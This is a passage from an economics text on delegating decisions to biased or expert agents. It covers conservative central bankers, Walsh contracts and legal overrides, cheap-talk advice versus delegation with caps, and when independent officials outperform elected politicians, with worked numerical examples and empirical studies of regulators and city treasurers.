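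The shock consists of s, which wage-setters see before they sign wage contracts, and u, which arrives afterwards. Monetary policy can soften the effect of u on output but not the effect of s, because wages already reflect the inflation the policymaker will choose in response to s. Under discretion the policymaker responds to s anyway, so the inflation bias becomes λ(k − s), which is larger when wage-setters foresee an adverse shock. A fixed penalty of λk removes the average bias, but inflation still varies with s, which does nothing to stabilise output.

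A more conservative delegate reduces those movements, at the price of a weaker response to u. If the penalty changes to λ′k to suit the delegate, the condition for the best weight has the same form as Rogoff's, with the variance of s in place of k² and the variance of u in place of σ²:

λ′σₛ²(1 + λ′)³ = σᵤ²(λ − λ′)

If each part of the shock has a variance of 2, an unbiased delegate with a fixed penalty leaves an average loss of 4.5. A delegate with λ′ = 0.31 and a matching penalty reduces the loss to about 3.73, and full commitment would reduce it to 3.5. Some bias is always worthwhile here, for the same reason as in Rogoff's model.

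This holds only if the government cannot adjust the penalty every year to what wage-setters know, and few contracts could do that. Svensson reached a similar conclusion in a different way. If low output this year tends to mean low output next year, a constant target removes only the average inflation bias. A target that changes with the state of the economy removes the rest of the bias but leaves inflation too variable. Giving that target to a conservative central banker corrects the excess variability.

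### Who enforces the contract, and what does it measure?

McCallum's objection, that delegation only moves the commitment problem from the bank to the government, is especially strong against contracts. Once people have signed wage agreements expecting zero inflation, the government would like inflation one point higher than the contract delivers. Waiving the penalty would reduce the public's loss by 1 whatever the shock, so the government is tempted to do it every year. Dismissing Rogoff's best delegate would reduce the loss by only about 0.5 in a year without a shock, but by 1.5 after a shock of −2 and by 3 after a shock of −4. A contract therefore needs protection every year, while a biased delegate needs it mainly in bad years.

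Piga describes how Henrik Jensen formalised the objection in 1997. In Jensen's model, the government can renegotiate the delegation at a fixed cost after people have formed their expectations, and some inflation bias returns even under a Walsh contract. Walsh answered that laws are harder to change than policies, especially when a change requires a supermajority or a public announcement. He also noted that a government could get the same result by firing any central banker who lets inflation exceed a set limit. The threat is credible if the government has other candidates, because it wants low inflation in future even when it privately welcomes this year's surprise inflation.

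The protection a law provides varies by country. New Zealand's Parliament reduced its central bank's economic objectives to one with the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023*, and took the bill through every stage in one day, 12 December 2023. A government with a similar majority could presumably loosen a mandate just as quickly.

Another problem is measurement. Strong incentives suit a job with one result that everyone can observe. Monetary policy comes close to this in the long run, when its main effect is on the price level. In the short run, the delegate has to balance inflation against output, and nobody can easily check whether the balance was right. Walsh recommended weaker incentives in that case, perhaps with some limits on the delegate's freedom.

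The delegate should not choose its performance measure alone. In another of Walsh's models, central bankers who set their own measure choose inflation and nothing else, however much the public cares about jobs. Rogoff's logic applies to them too, since a conservative central banker gains by handing policy to someone even more conservative. Even an agreed measure can shift. New Zealand's central bank had a target of 0–2% for consumer price inflation, and expected inflation on the official index to exceed 3% in 1995. But it argued that "underlying" inflation, by its own estimate, would peak at 1.9%.

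### What the statutes provide

Mihov and Sibert found few real examples of Walsh contracts or of targets set deliberately low. Walsh considered the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* the closest to a contract. It made price stability the bank's primary function and required the finance minister and the Governor to agree public targets before each appointment. The government could remove a Governor who performed inadequately against the targets. The agreements also listed excuses for missing the target, including natural disasters, livestock disease and changes in indirect taxes, so they partly resembled the ideal rule.

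The same Act contained an override much like Lohmann's. On the minister's advice, the Governor-General could order the bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to twelve months, and could renew the order. The minister had to publish the order and lay it before Parliament. Ministers could not avoid this disclosure by giving instructions on the exchange rate, because the bank's Governor could refuse to follow any that conflicted with price stability until the government made a formal override order. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, which replaced the 1989 law, keeps a power to set a different objective.

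In Britain, the Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert worry that a government could interpret this phrase too broadly. Canada's finance minister can give the Bank of Canada a written directive after consulting its governor and obtaining cabinet approval, and must publish the directive.

None of these governments appears to have used its modern override power. New Zealand openly replaced its monetary policy committee's remit in 2021 (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2021), but this changed the committee's instructions rather than overruling a decision.

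An override power can have a large effect even if nobody uses it. In 1939 New Zealand's Parliament required the central bank to carry out any government decision that the finance minister sent it in writing. Graham and Smith, in a history for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2012), report that no minister formally invoked this power, but that the possibility of a direction, together with the power to make regulations, kept monetary policy under government control. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of a delegate's independence. There may be none because interference is too difficult for the government to consider, or because it is so easy that the delegate always obeys.

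### Choosing a device

The table gives the average loss in the original example, where wage-setters know nothing about the shock in advance.

| Device | Average loss | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on an unbiased delegate | 3.0 | One measurable result, and an enforcer whom the government cannot easily sway | The government waives the penalty |
| Target below the best rate | 3.0 | Payment by results is impractical, and the delegate's preferences are well known | People stop believing a target that the delegate keeps missing |
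| Reputation alone | 3.0 at best | A patient policymaker with no final term, and shocks that the public can see | War, or an approaching departure |
| Biased delegate with an override | 3.37 to 3.44 in the cases above | Rare, severe shocks that nobody can describe in advance | Interference is too cheap |
| Biased delegate alone | 3.47 | Moderate shocks, and results that are harder to judge than a candidate's character | A crisis that calls for flexibility |

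A principal who can measure the result and enforce a penalty should prefer an unbiased delegate, and should add bias only if the temptation varies in ways the contract cannot adjust for. When the result is hard to measure, choosing the right person matters more than choosing the right incentives. In that case, an override that visibly hurts the principal politically when used is a sensible precaution against having chosen someone too extreme.

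## Asking a biased expert for advice or giving them the decision

In Rogoff's model, the government knows as much as the central banker, so the central banker is useful only because of the bias. Many principals instead delegate decisions because the other person knows more. A company's headquarters might let a regional manager decide how large a new factory should be, because the manager knows the local suppliers and workers. If the manager also likes running a large division, headquarters puts up with that bias to use the manager's knowledge.

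We can tell whether a bias is a remedy or a drawback by asking whether the principal would prefer an equally knowledgeable expert without it. Headquarters would put such an expert in charge of the factory, but Rogoff's government would turn one down, because an unbiased central banker would bring back the inflation bias.

### Why a biased adviser can give only coarse advice

Headquarters could instead keep the decision and ask the manager for advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can convey when the adviser and the decision-maker want somewhat different things. In the standard example, the best capacity for headquarters is θ, which only the manager knows and which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Headquarters' loss is the square of the gap between θ and the capacity it builds, and the manager wants a capacity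 of θ + b.

With b = 0.1, the manager would report a figure 0.1 too high if headquarters believed exact reports, and 0.2 too high if headquarters subtracted 0.1 from every report. Whatever amount headquarters subtracts, the manager gains by exaggerating by a little more than that, so headquarters cannot take exact figures at face value.

Headquarters can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the manager says only whether θ is below or above 0.3. Headquarters then builds the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If θ is exactly 0.3, the manager wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and is indifferent between the messages. The manager prefers 0.15 for any lower θ and 0.65 for any higher θ, and so has no reason to lie.

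For this to work with more messages, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1 there is no room for a third range, because the upper two alone would need more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. In general, N messages are believable only if b is below 1/[2N(N − 1)]. That allows two messages when b is below 1/4, three when it is below 1/12 and four when it is below 1/24. Headquarters' average loss is then

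1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss there would be if the N ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. When b = 0.2, the manager can credibly report only whether θ is above or below 0.1, so headquarters usually learns very little. When b reaches 1/4, headquarters learns nothing. The ranges are narrowest at the bottom of the scale, so the advice is most precise when the manager recommends a small factory, even though the manager prefers larger ones.

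The formula assumes that the two sides use as many messages as they credibly can. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, note that both prefer this, although headquarters could instead ignore its manager, who would then say nothing useful. In their own model, a good sales forecast widens the disagreement because it increases the manager's desired expansion by more than headquarters'. The manager's account of local conditions therefore becomes less credible when the market looks promising.

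Advice can be much better if headquarters can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one, in which an expert can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Headquarters can then assume that missing evidence is unfavourable, which gives the manager a reason to produce it. A principal should therefore find out how much of an expert's knowledge can be checked before giving up the decision.

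### What delegation costs

A manager who makes the decision has no reason to exaggerate. The manager builds θ + b, and headquarters loses b² every time. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this loss with the loss from relying on advice and found that a principal should delegate unless the disagreement is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The table gives headquarters' average loss in the factory example. The last column is for a manager who may not exceed a maximum, a case discussed below.

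| Manager's bias b | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Delegate freely | Delegate with a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

If headquarters decides alone, it builds 0.5 and its expected loss is 1/12, the variance of θ. Free delegation does better when the bias b is below the standard deviation of θ, about 0.29. A principal who knows less can therefore gain from delegating to a more biased expert.

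In this example, free delegation beats advice whenever advice is worth having. With two or more messages, the second term of the advice formula alone is at least b², the loss from delegation, and the first term adds to it. Vague advice wastes so much of the manager's knowledge that headquarters prefers a decision that is always off by b. A neutral mediator who hears the manager and recommends a capacity helps only a little. Jain and Roy's formulas give losses of 0.030, 0.053 and 0.070 with a mediator in the three rows.

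Dessein also found cases in which the principal should give the decision to an intermediary who knows no more than the principal but whose preferences are closer to the expert's. Suppose that b = 0.3 and that headquarters puts a deputy with a bias of 0.15 in charge. The manager and the deputy disagree by only 0.15, so the manager can send the deputy two believable messages, whereas headquarters would have learned nothing from the manager. The average loss falls to 0.066, lower than under advice or free delegation. The deputy's bias is useful here even though headquarters has no commitment problem with the outside world, because it makes the manager more willing to share information.

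Many principals would like to delegate but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping one usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the disagreement is extreme. Experts who fear a veto have to propose something the principal will accept, so they again have a reason to distort what they report. The override in Lohmann's model avoids this problem because the government observes the shock itself.

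### Limiting the delegate's choices

Headquarters can do better than free delegation by setting a maximum. The idea of letting an expert choose freely within limits goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. When b = 0.2, the best maximum is 0.8. The manager still builds θ + 0.2 whenever θ is below 0.6, and builds 0.8 otherwise. If the manager chooses 0.8, headquarters can infer only that θ lies between 0.6 and 1, and it would have built 0.8 itself with that information. The maximum therefore stops the manager from overbuilding on average when θ is above 0.6, and headquarters loses only the benefit of the manager's knowledge of where θ lies within that range.

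In general, the best maximum in this example is 1 − b, and the average loss is b² − (4/3)b³. With this maximum, some delegation is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5, compared with 0.29 without one. Firms often work this way, letting local managers approve investments up to a certain size and reserving larger ones for their superiors. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, show that when the bias is small, a maximum is the best arrangement for almost all common distributions of θ. They also find that if low values of θ are much more likely than high ones and the bias is large, the principal may do best to ignore the expert.

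Holmström pointed out in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) that delegating a decision is equivalent to asking for information and promising to use it in a particular way. In the example, headquarters promises to build what the manager wants, up to the maximum. The promise is time-inconsistent because once the manager has revealed θ, headquarters would rather build θ than θ + b. A manager who foresees this will not reveal θ. So a principal who delegates to gain information also needs a way to commit to the promise.

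A company's owners can usually overrule their employees, so the power they delegate is, in a phrase that Alonso and Matouschek quote, "loaned, not owned". In their model, headquarters deals with a series of managers who can see whether it kept its word in the past. Suppose that after a single breach, managers never trust headquarters again, and it can get only ordinary advice from them. In the three rows of the table, headquarters will then respect the manager's choices if it gives the next decision at least 0.31, 0.56 or 0.75 times as much weight as the current one. Headquarters has to be more patient when the manager is more biased. If it isn't patient enough, it can still offer the manager a short list of options, as a dean might let a department hire either two junior professors or one senior one.

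A principal can also use payments to influence the expert. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, find that the principal could pay enough to align the expert's interests fully with its own and then delegate, but that it always does better to spend less and accept some bias.

### Choosing a delegate when both reasons apply

A principal who delegates only for information should choose the least biased of several equally knowledgeable experts. Political scientists call this the ally principle. A principal who delegates for commitment should choose someone whose preferences differ from the principal's by a specific amount and in a specific direction. The two recommendations conflict only if one measures an expert's bias from the principal's own preferences.

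Suppose suppliers set their prices before headquarters or the manager decides on the factory, and charge more if they expect a large one. Each unit of expected capacity adds 0.2 to headquarters' loss. Once prices are fixed, headquarters would want to build θ, and suppliers know this. If headquarters could commit to building x less than θ, it would lose x² from the wrong capacity but save 0.2x on supplies, so the best x is 0.1. The ideal manager therefore knows θ and prefers a factory 0.1 smaller than θ.

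Headquarters should judge other managers by their distance from that ideal. A manager who leans 0.2 low causes an extra loss of 0.01, while one who leans 0.1 high causes an extra loss of 0.04, despite being closer to headquarters' own view. Without the supplier problem, free delegation beats deciding alone if the manager leans by up to 0.29 in either direction. With the supplier problem, free delegation is still better if the manager leans up to about 0.41 low, but only up to 0.21 high.

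The limits on the manager should shift too. For a manager who leans 0.1 high, the best maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.7. A manager who leans 0.3 low is more cautious than headquarters needs, so the useful limit is a minimum, here 0.1. A principal who has deliberately chosen a cautious delegate should therefore mainly limit how cautious the delegate can be.

These figures assume that the managers' preferences differ from headquarters' by a fixed amount and that the managers respond fully to what they know. A manager with the right bias therefore solves the whole problem, as does a central banker with a lower output target. Rogoff's delegate instead puts a different weight on inflation, and so also responds too little to shocks. The models also make the strong assumption that the principal is equally uncertain about every policy, and Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*,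 show that many results about delegation depend on it. If headquarters could build a standard factory whose results it could predict well, it would have less reason to delegate the decision.

Monetary policy can involve both reasons for delegating. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) studies a central bank that shares the public's aims but has information about the economy that the public lacks. The bank is tempted to say every year that conditions justify a stimulus, and nobody can check whether they do. Under fairly general conditions, the best solution is a legal cap on inflation, below which the bank can choose freely. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

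In the running example (λ = 1, k = 2, σ² = 4), with normally distributed shocks, the best legal maximum on inflation for an unbiased central bank is about 0.4. It reduces the public's average loss from 5.0 to about 3.69, compared with 4.0 under a rigid zero-inflation rule and 3.47 under Rogoff's best delegate. The bank reaches the maximum in about three years out of four, and then cannot raise inflation further in response to a bad shock, whereas Rogoff's delegate still can. But a legal maximum does not require the government to judge a candidate's preferences, and anyone can check whether inflation has exceeded it.

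## Which decisions suit elected politicians and which suit independent officials

The delegates discussed so far are useful because they want something different from the principal or know something the principal does not. But an official and a politician with the same aims and knowledge can still behave differently, because different people judge their work. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini use this difference to explain which decisions a society should hand to independent officials.

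Politicians want to be re-elected. Senior officials, such as central bank governors, want others in their profession to think they are capable, because a good reputation brings better jobs or is satisfying in itself. Economists call this second motive career concerns. Alesina and Tabellini have no doubt that Alan Greenspan cared how people rated his handling of monetary policy, even though he retired after chairing the Federal Reserve.

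In this theory, independent officials differ from politicians in their incentives but can have the same preferences. Its case for independence would therefore hold even if McCallum and Blinder were right that there is no inflation bias to correct. The principal also does not have to find someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does by the right amount.

### One task and two kinds of judge

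Alesina and Tabellini model the result of a policy as the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck. The policymaker dislikes effort and chooses how much to make before learning their ability for the task. Everyone else sees only the result. A contract like Walsh's would make an official the better choice for every task, but Alesina and Tabellini assume that the results of public policy are too hard to define and verify for such a contract to work. Each policymaker therefore works only to impress an audience.

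The official's audience estimates ability by subtracting the effort it expected from the result and then judging how much of any surprise was luck. If ability has variance V and luck has variance N, the audience attributes a share V/(V + N) of the surprise to ability, so an extra unit of effort raises the official's perceived ability by that fraction of a unit. In equilibrium the audience predicts effort correctly, but an official who made less effort than expected would look less able.

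Voters only have to decide whether the incumbent did at least as well as an average replacement would have. Extra effort helps a politician only if it lifts a result from just below that standard to just above it. The more ability and luck vary, the less likely a close result is, and the less a politician can expect to gain from extra effort.

Suppose that effort costs half its square, and that a unit of reputation and a term in office are each worth 1. The two then choose these levels of effort:

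official: V/(V + N)

politician: 0.4/√(V + N)

The number 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. The ideal effort is 1. With N = 1, the formulas give:

| Variance of ability V | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

How hard politicians and officials work depends on the values chosen for office and reputation, but the following pattern does not. The politician works harder when almost anyone could do the job equally well, because the official then has little to prove, and the official works harder when some people would do the job far better than others. Officials do not have to be more gifted than politicians for this to hold, because the pattern comes from their stronger incentive to appear gifted.

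Technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort, suit officials for the same reason. If the official's audience values talent by how much it improves results, doubling the importance of ability has the same effect as multiplying V by four. Alesina and Tabellini note that governments do tend to leave technical work, such as managing public debt and regulating utilities, to officials.

More luck weakens the incentives of both the politician and the official, because results then reveal less about the person who produced them. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor measurement is no reason to prefer a politician. But in their formulas, luck reduces the official's incentive faster than the politician's. With V = 1, the politician works harder than the official once N exceeds about 5.3. An official therefore needs an audience that can distinguish skill from luck. Professional peers can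 often do this for technical tasks when voters cannot, but a principal should check that such peers exist outside the agency.

The model implies that an official should run foreign policy, because ability at diplomacy surely varies a great deal, yet elected politicians almost always run it. The explanation is in what a legislature can write into an official's instructions.

### Several aims under one mandate

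Alesina and Tabellini's earlier draft, also titled *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2004), extends the model to several tasks; they published this extension separately in 2008. It also assumes that lawmakers must write an official's mandate in advance, in simple terms that do not change with circumstances. A politician has no fixed mandate and pursues whatever voters want at the time.

Suppose that voters will care about only one of two tasks, and that nobody knows which when the law is written. The official works on the task in the mandate, because success at that task earns a reputation. If results depend only on ability and effort, and ability has a standard deviation of 0.5, the official's effort is 1 and the politician's is 0.8. The official then does better only if the mandate has more than an 80% chance of still matching what voters want. Voters who dislike risk would require a higher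 chance. Alesina and Tabellini use this reasoning to explain why politicians keep foreign policy, where aims shift with events, but often delegate monetary policy, where few people dispute the aim of low inflation.

Politicians can combine the two advantages by giving the official only instrument independence, as in Britain, and updating the goal from time to time. This arrangement stops working when the goal depends on so many contingencies that politicians end up giving orders.

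Politicians are also better at compensating losers. Suppose a new road would benefit a whole region but harm property owners along the route. An official whose mandate is to build the best road may build a better one than a politician would, but has no reason to pay the owners and perhaps no authority to do so. A politician who needs the owners' votes will include compensation in the deal. This matters most when policies interact unpredictably, because legislators then cannot name the losers in advance. The drawback of this flexibility is that politicians have weaker incentives to work hard in any one area, since a failure in another can still lose them the election.

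Independent officials do better than politicians under time inconsistency. In Alesina and Tabellini's version, effort against inflation is worthwhile, but effort the public did not expect raises unemployment by an equal amount. Once expectations are fixed, voters' gain from lower inflation and their loss from higher unemployment cancel out, so a politician makes no effort against inflation. With the same numbers as before, the politician's effort is 0.4 on jobs and 0 on inflation. An official judged equally on both does little better, with 0.5 on jobs and 0 on inflation. If one agency answers only for inflation and another only for jobs, each makes the full effort of 1.

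The inflation agency in this model resembles Rogoff's zealot, but its bias comes from its mandate, so the person running it may share the public's aims exactly. The narrow mandate does no harm because the model has no shocks that call for flexibility. In Rogoff's model, which does have such shocks, the agency would stabilise output as poorly as the zealot. A useful bias can therefore come from career concerns instead of unusual tastes, but someone still has to decide how large it should be.

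Officials are also better suited to decisions about policies with early costs and late benefits. They often serve longer terms than politicians, and they can still be blamed for a short-sighted decision in later jobs, whereas voters may have moved on to other issues. Sometimes a watchdog can correct politicians' short-sightedness without taking the decision itself, by telling voters what the politicians are doing. Better-informed voters will reward different behaviour. Alesina and Tabellini thought that the European Commission's warnings about budget deficits had influenced governments, even though countries broke the rules without paying fines.

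Lastly, officials are harder than politicians for a small group with a large stake to influence, at least where courts work well. The group can legally contribute to a politician's campaign, but has to bribe an official. Officials lose this advantage where the police rarely catch people who pay bribes, and may also lose it where an industry can offer its regulator a lucrative job later. Career concerns then work against the public, since the official wants to impress the industry.

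### What politicians delegate when they choose

The results so far describe how voters would assign tasks if they could do so before knowing their own place in society. In practice, politicians usually assign them. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) ask which tasks politicians would delegate if they cared only about winning elections and enjoying the benefits of office.

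In the model, voters do not punish a politician for delegating the wrong tasks, because the challenger would make the same choice. If voters are indifferent to risk and policy does not redistribute, the incumbent's chance of re-election is one half however tasks are divided. Politicians then keep tasks that bring them private benefits and delegate those that are merely hard work. They also gain by holding several tasks, since voters cannot punish failure in one task separately.

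Redistribution is especially valuable to elected politicians. Suppose there are three voters and a budget whose size depends on the policymaker's ability and effort. The incumbent needs two votes, and so gives half of the budget to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Voters know from experience whom the incumbent favours but not whom the challenger would favour, so each expects a third of the challenger's budget.

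If ability averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and luck plays no part, the challenger would produce a budget of about 2.3, worth 0.77 to each voter on average. The incumbent can give two voters the same amount with a budget of only 1.53. Effort therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.30, and the incumbent's chance of re-election is about 78%, so no politician would willingly give up a task like this.

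Voters, by contrast, would prefer an official instructed to divide the budget equally. Alesina and Tabellini cite Stuti Khemani's comparison of two Indian bodies that distributed money to the states. Transfers by the Finance Commission, an independent agency that followed stated criteria such as poverty, matched the aims of fairness more closely than transfers by the Planning Commission, which included politicians. But if lawmakers cannot write down a fair rule, an official might divide the money arbitrarily. Voters who dislike risk may then prefer a politician, who must at least please a majority.

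Politicians keep control of trade policy because industries that compete for protection will pay for it in campaign contributions. They are more willing to delegate the regulation of a single industry, because a lobby without rivals has more bargaining power and can contribute less.

Politicians also like to delegate tasks in which much can go wrong through bad luck, because an official can take the blame. When voters dislike risk, an incumbent benefits if they know more about the incumbent's ability than the challenger's, and tasks with clear results reveal that ability. But politicians do not always prefer to keep the clear tasks and delegate the risky ones, because clear results also require more effort.

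Voters blame the official instead of the politician only if the politician gives up control completely. This helps explain why governments rarely delegate any part of fiscal policy (taxes and public spending). Few politicians would give up all of it, and if they gave up only part, voters would still hold them responsible. Yet time inconsistency is at least as common in fiscal policy as in monetary policy, and Blinder proposed in 1997 that an independent agency take over some taxing and spending decisions.

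A government's decision to delegate a task is therefore weak evidence that the task suits an independent official. These predictions assume that voters draw no conclusions about politicians from what they delegate. If politicians could win votes by delegating the right tasks, they would have a reason to do so.

### When elections lead to pandering

The policymakers in Alesina and Tabellini's model have no opinions about what to do. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole assume that policymakers do have opinions, and ask when the threat of losing office improves their decisions. A "judge" in this model is any official whose job does not depend on what they decide.

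Officials make two decisions in sequence, each with a right answer that they know and the public does not. The public's best guess is right with probability p. A share g of potential officials want what the public would want if it had the facts, and the rest want the opposite. A politician faces re-election after making the first decision. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two when p = 0.6 and g = 0.7.

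| Who decides | Formula | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2p | 1.20 |
| An official with a secure job | 2g | 1.40 |
| A politician who values office above all | p + g | 1.30 |
| A politician who cares more about the decision | g[1 + g + 2p(1 − g)] | 1.44 |
| A politician who values office, when voters soon learn who was right | 1 + g | 1.70 |

A politician who values office above all else does whatever is popular in the first term, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. Voters learn nothing about the politician from this, so the election does not help them remove bad ones. Such a politician can never do better than both a referendum and an official with secure tenure. If the public were right 80% of the time, a referendum would be the best of the three.

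A politician who cares more about the decision follows their own judgement, and voters can then replace some politicians whose aims differ from the voters' own. Maskin and Tirole expect this when the stakes are high enough for politicians to think of their place in history, as when deciding whether to go to war. They conclude that elected politicians, or the public itself, should make the most important decisions.

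The last row shows the effect of feedback. If voters are likely to find out before the election whether a decision was right, even a politician who wants only to stay in office has a reason to make the right one. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to use a secure official. Another reason is that the right answer takes a lot of time or money to find, because a politician who intends to follow opinion polls gains nothing from expert research. Maskin and Tirole also favour secure officials when a majority is likely to do serious harm to a minority. But they would give secure officials less discretion than politicians, since voters cannot use an official's choices to decide whom to keep.

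Both theories recommend officials for technical tasks, but they disagree about what makes officials perform well. Maskin and Tirole's officials are secure in their jobs and can ignore everyone's opinion because they care about the decision itself. Alesina and Tabellini's officials work only because they care how others judge them. A principal who is unsure which theory fits should protect the delegate from dismissal over unpopular decisions and publish enough about the delegate's work for other experts to judge it.

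### The democratic objection

A critic could accept all these results and still oppose delegation. Even if an independent official always produced outcomes that voters liked better, voters would still live under the decisions of someone they did not choose and cannot remove. On this view, people have a right to an equal say over who governs them, and good outcomes do not make up for losing it.

The objection is especially strong when the official has to make value judgements. Economists can estimate how much unemployment it would take to reduce inflation by a percentage point, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much unemployment is acceptable. Rogoff's central banker makes that choice by putting a weight on inflation that the public rejects, and is appointed for that reason. The public was not asked to approve this arrangement either. Alesina and Tabellini imagine voters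 assigning tasks in a constitution, but they also say that politicians delegate for their own convenience. Many people who now live under a central bank law were children, or not yet born, when a legislature passed it.

Elected politicians can keep some control over an independent central bank by setting its goal and by changing the law. Setting the goal removes much of the value judgement from the official's job, but usually leaves open how much lost output is acceptable. Changing the law is a further check, but a law that is very easy to change provides little commitment.

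Another reply is that elections give the public less control than the objection implies. Voters have one vote with which to judge dozens of policies, and a politician may do what voters guess is best rather than what serves their interests. Commitment, as in the inflation model, also benefits later voters, not only those who first agreed to it. But this argument depends on everyone sharing the benefit. It doesn't apply to a group that loses year after year so that others can gain.

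Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defends independence but takes the objection seriously. In *Unelected Power* (Tucker 2019), he would delegate only when politicians would otherwise struggle to commit to a settled goal. The goal should have wide public support. It should also be clear enough for outsiders to monitor whether the agency is achieving it, even if the agency is expert. A committee of members with equal power should make the decisions.

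Tucker criticises economists who defend independence only with the theory of time inconsistency. An insulated agency can bind a government only if the public supports it and watches what it does, so on Tucker's view legitimacy helps make the commitment work. This weakens the idea that a society must choose between democratic support and credible policy.

Tucker also worries about powers accumulating in one institution. As a young official, he heard the head of the Treasury warn the Bank's governor that if the Bank gained control of monetary policy, it might have to give up bank supervision to avoid becoming an "overmighty citizen". The Bank gained control of monetary policy in 1997 and then lost supervision, but regained it in a stronger form after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Tucker and his colleagues then resisted proposals that the Bank should also supervise securities exchanges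 and steer lending towards particular uses.

Together, the replies justify delegating a narrow task whose goal elected politicians have chosen and most people accept, but they offer much less support for letting an official decide which large groups should gain and which should lose.

### Evidence from elected and appointed officials

American states and cities fill some of the same jobs in different ways, which allows a direct comparison. In some states voters elect the regulators who set electricity prices, and in others politicians appoint them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that appointment makes regulation one of many issues in the election for governor. Few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so the governor can please the power companies and lose few votes. Candidates for regulator have to win votes on electricity prices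 because they have no other issue to run on.

Besley describes an earlier version of the study, which followed 40 states that kept the same system from 1960 to 1997. After adjusting for costs, population and economic conditions, it found that households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less for electricity, in 1992 prices. The study compares states that may differ in ways it did not measure. Earlier research had found no consistent pattern, according to *Oust the Louse*, a later paper on regulation. Lower prices are also not always better for consumers. Alesina and Tabellini suggest that elected regulators may keep prices down at the expense of investment, which would be an example of short-termism.

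City treasurers provide a stronger test. *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* (Whalley, 2010) studied 301 Californian cities, some with elected treasurers and some with appointed ones. Elected treasurers usually need only live in the city and have no criminal conviction, while cities can choose appointed treasurers for their expertise. Cities with appointed treasurers paid 17% to 31% less to borrow, depending on which other differences between cities the study controlled for.

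Well-run cities might be more likely to appoint their treasurers, so Whalley also used 36 referendums on switching to appointment, ten of which passed. Cities where the proposal narrowly passed should closely resemble those where it narrowly failed. This comparison gave a reduction of 20% to 29%. As a further check, Whalley looked at city clerks, who have no role in borrowing. Appointing the clerk made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for other features of the city.

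The savings came mainly from refinancing old debt when interest rates were favourable, which takes skill and attention. For a typical city they were about $300,000 a year. The estimates rose from 13–23% in Whalley's first draft to 19–31% in the 2013 article, and ten successful referendums is a small sample. The study also cannot separate the effect of better incentives from that of better-qualified people, so it is stronger evidence for appointing officials to do technical work than for Alesina and Tabellini's explanation.

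The results for regulators and treasurers are compatible. Households can see their electricity bills, and candidates can learn what voters want from a single-issue election, but hardly any voters can tell whether a treasurer missed a chance to refinance. The appointed regulators also answered to elected governors, so the electricity study provides little evidence about truly independent regulators.

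Moszoro and Spiller (2018), in *Political Hazards and the Choice of Contracting*, found that mayors at greater risk of losing office were more likely to sell bonds by competitive bidding, and to choose bonds backed by a project's revenue instead of the city's taxes. The effect was stronger for elected mayors than for appointed city managers, and grew as elections approached. According to a Mercatus Center summary, these choices protect officials from referendums and accusations of favouritism but cost the city more. The higher cost is open to dispute, since Whalley cites research in which competitive bidding lowers borrowing costs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that elections change officials' behaviour than that they make it worse.

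### A checklist, with three examples

In the table below, each "yes" favours an independent official.

| Question | Interest rates | Bank bailouts | Income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can lawmakers state a widely supported goal that is likely to last? | Yes, low and stable inflation | Partly: people want safe banks but disagree about who should pay | No, views on fair taxes change with elections |
| Does the task need unusual ability that outside experts can judge? | Yes | Yes, for judging whether a bank can survive | Only for forecasting and technical drafting |
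| Will a government be tempted to drop a good plan or ignore later costs? | Yes | Yes, once a large bank is failing | Yes, for example to tax investments after people have made them |
| Do small groups have large stakes? | Sometimes | Yes, the banks' owners and creditors | Yes, in particular exemptions |
| Can an official act without choosing winners and losers among large groups? | Mostly | Not if taxpayers may bear the losses | No |

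A principal should settle two questions first rather than simply count the answers. If the goal is unlikely to last, or if the task is to choose between large groups, the decision should normally stay with elected politicians, even if they are strongly tempted to misuse it. Otherwise, the principal can use the other answers to judge how much there is to gain from delegation.

Setting interest rates suits independent officials, provided that elected politicians set the goal. Rate changes help borrowers at the expense of savers, or vice versa, but the bank does not choose them for that purpose, and many of the gains and losses reverse when rates move back. The case for independence would weaken if a central bank began directing cheap loans to industries it favoured.

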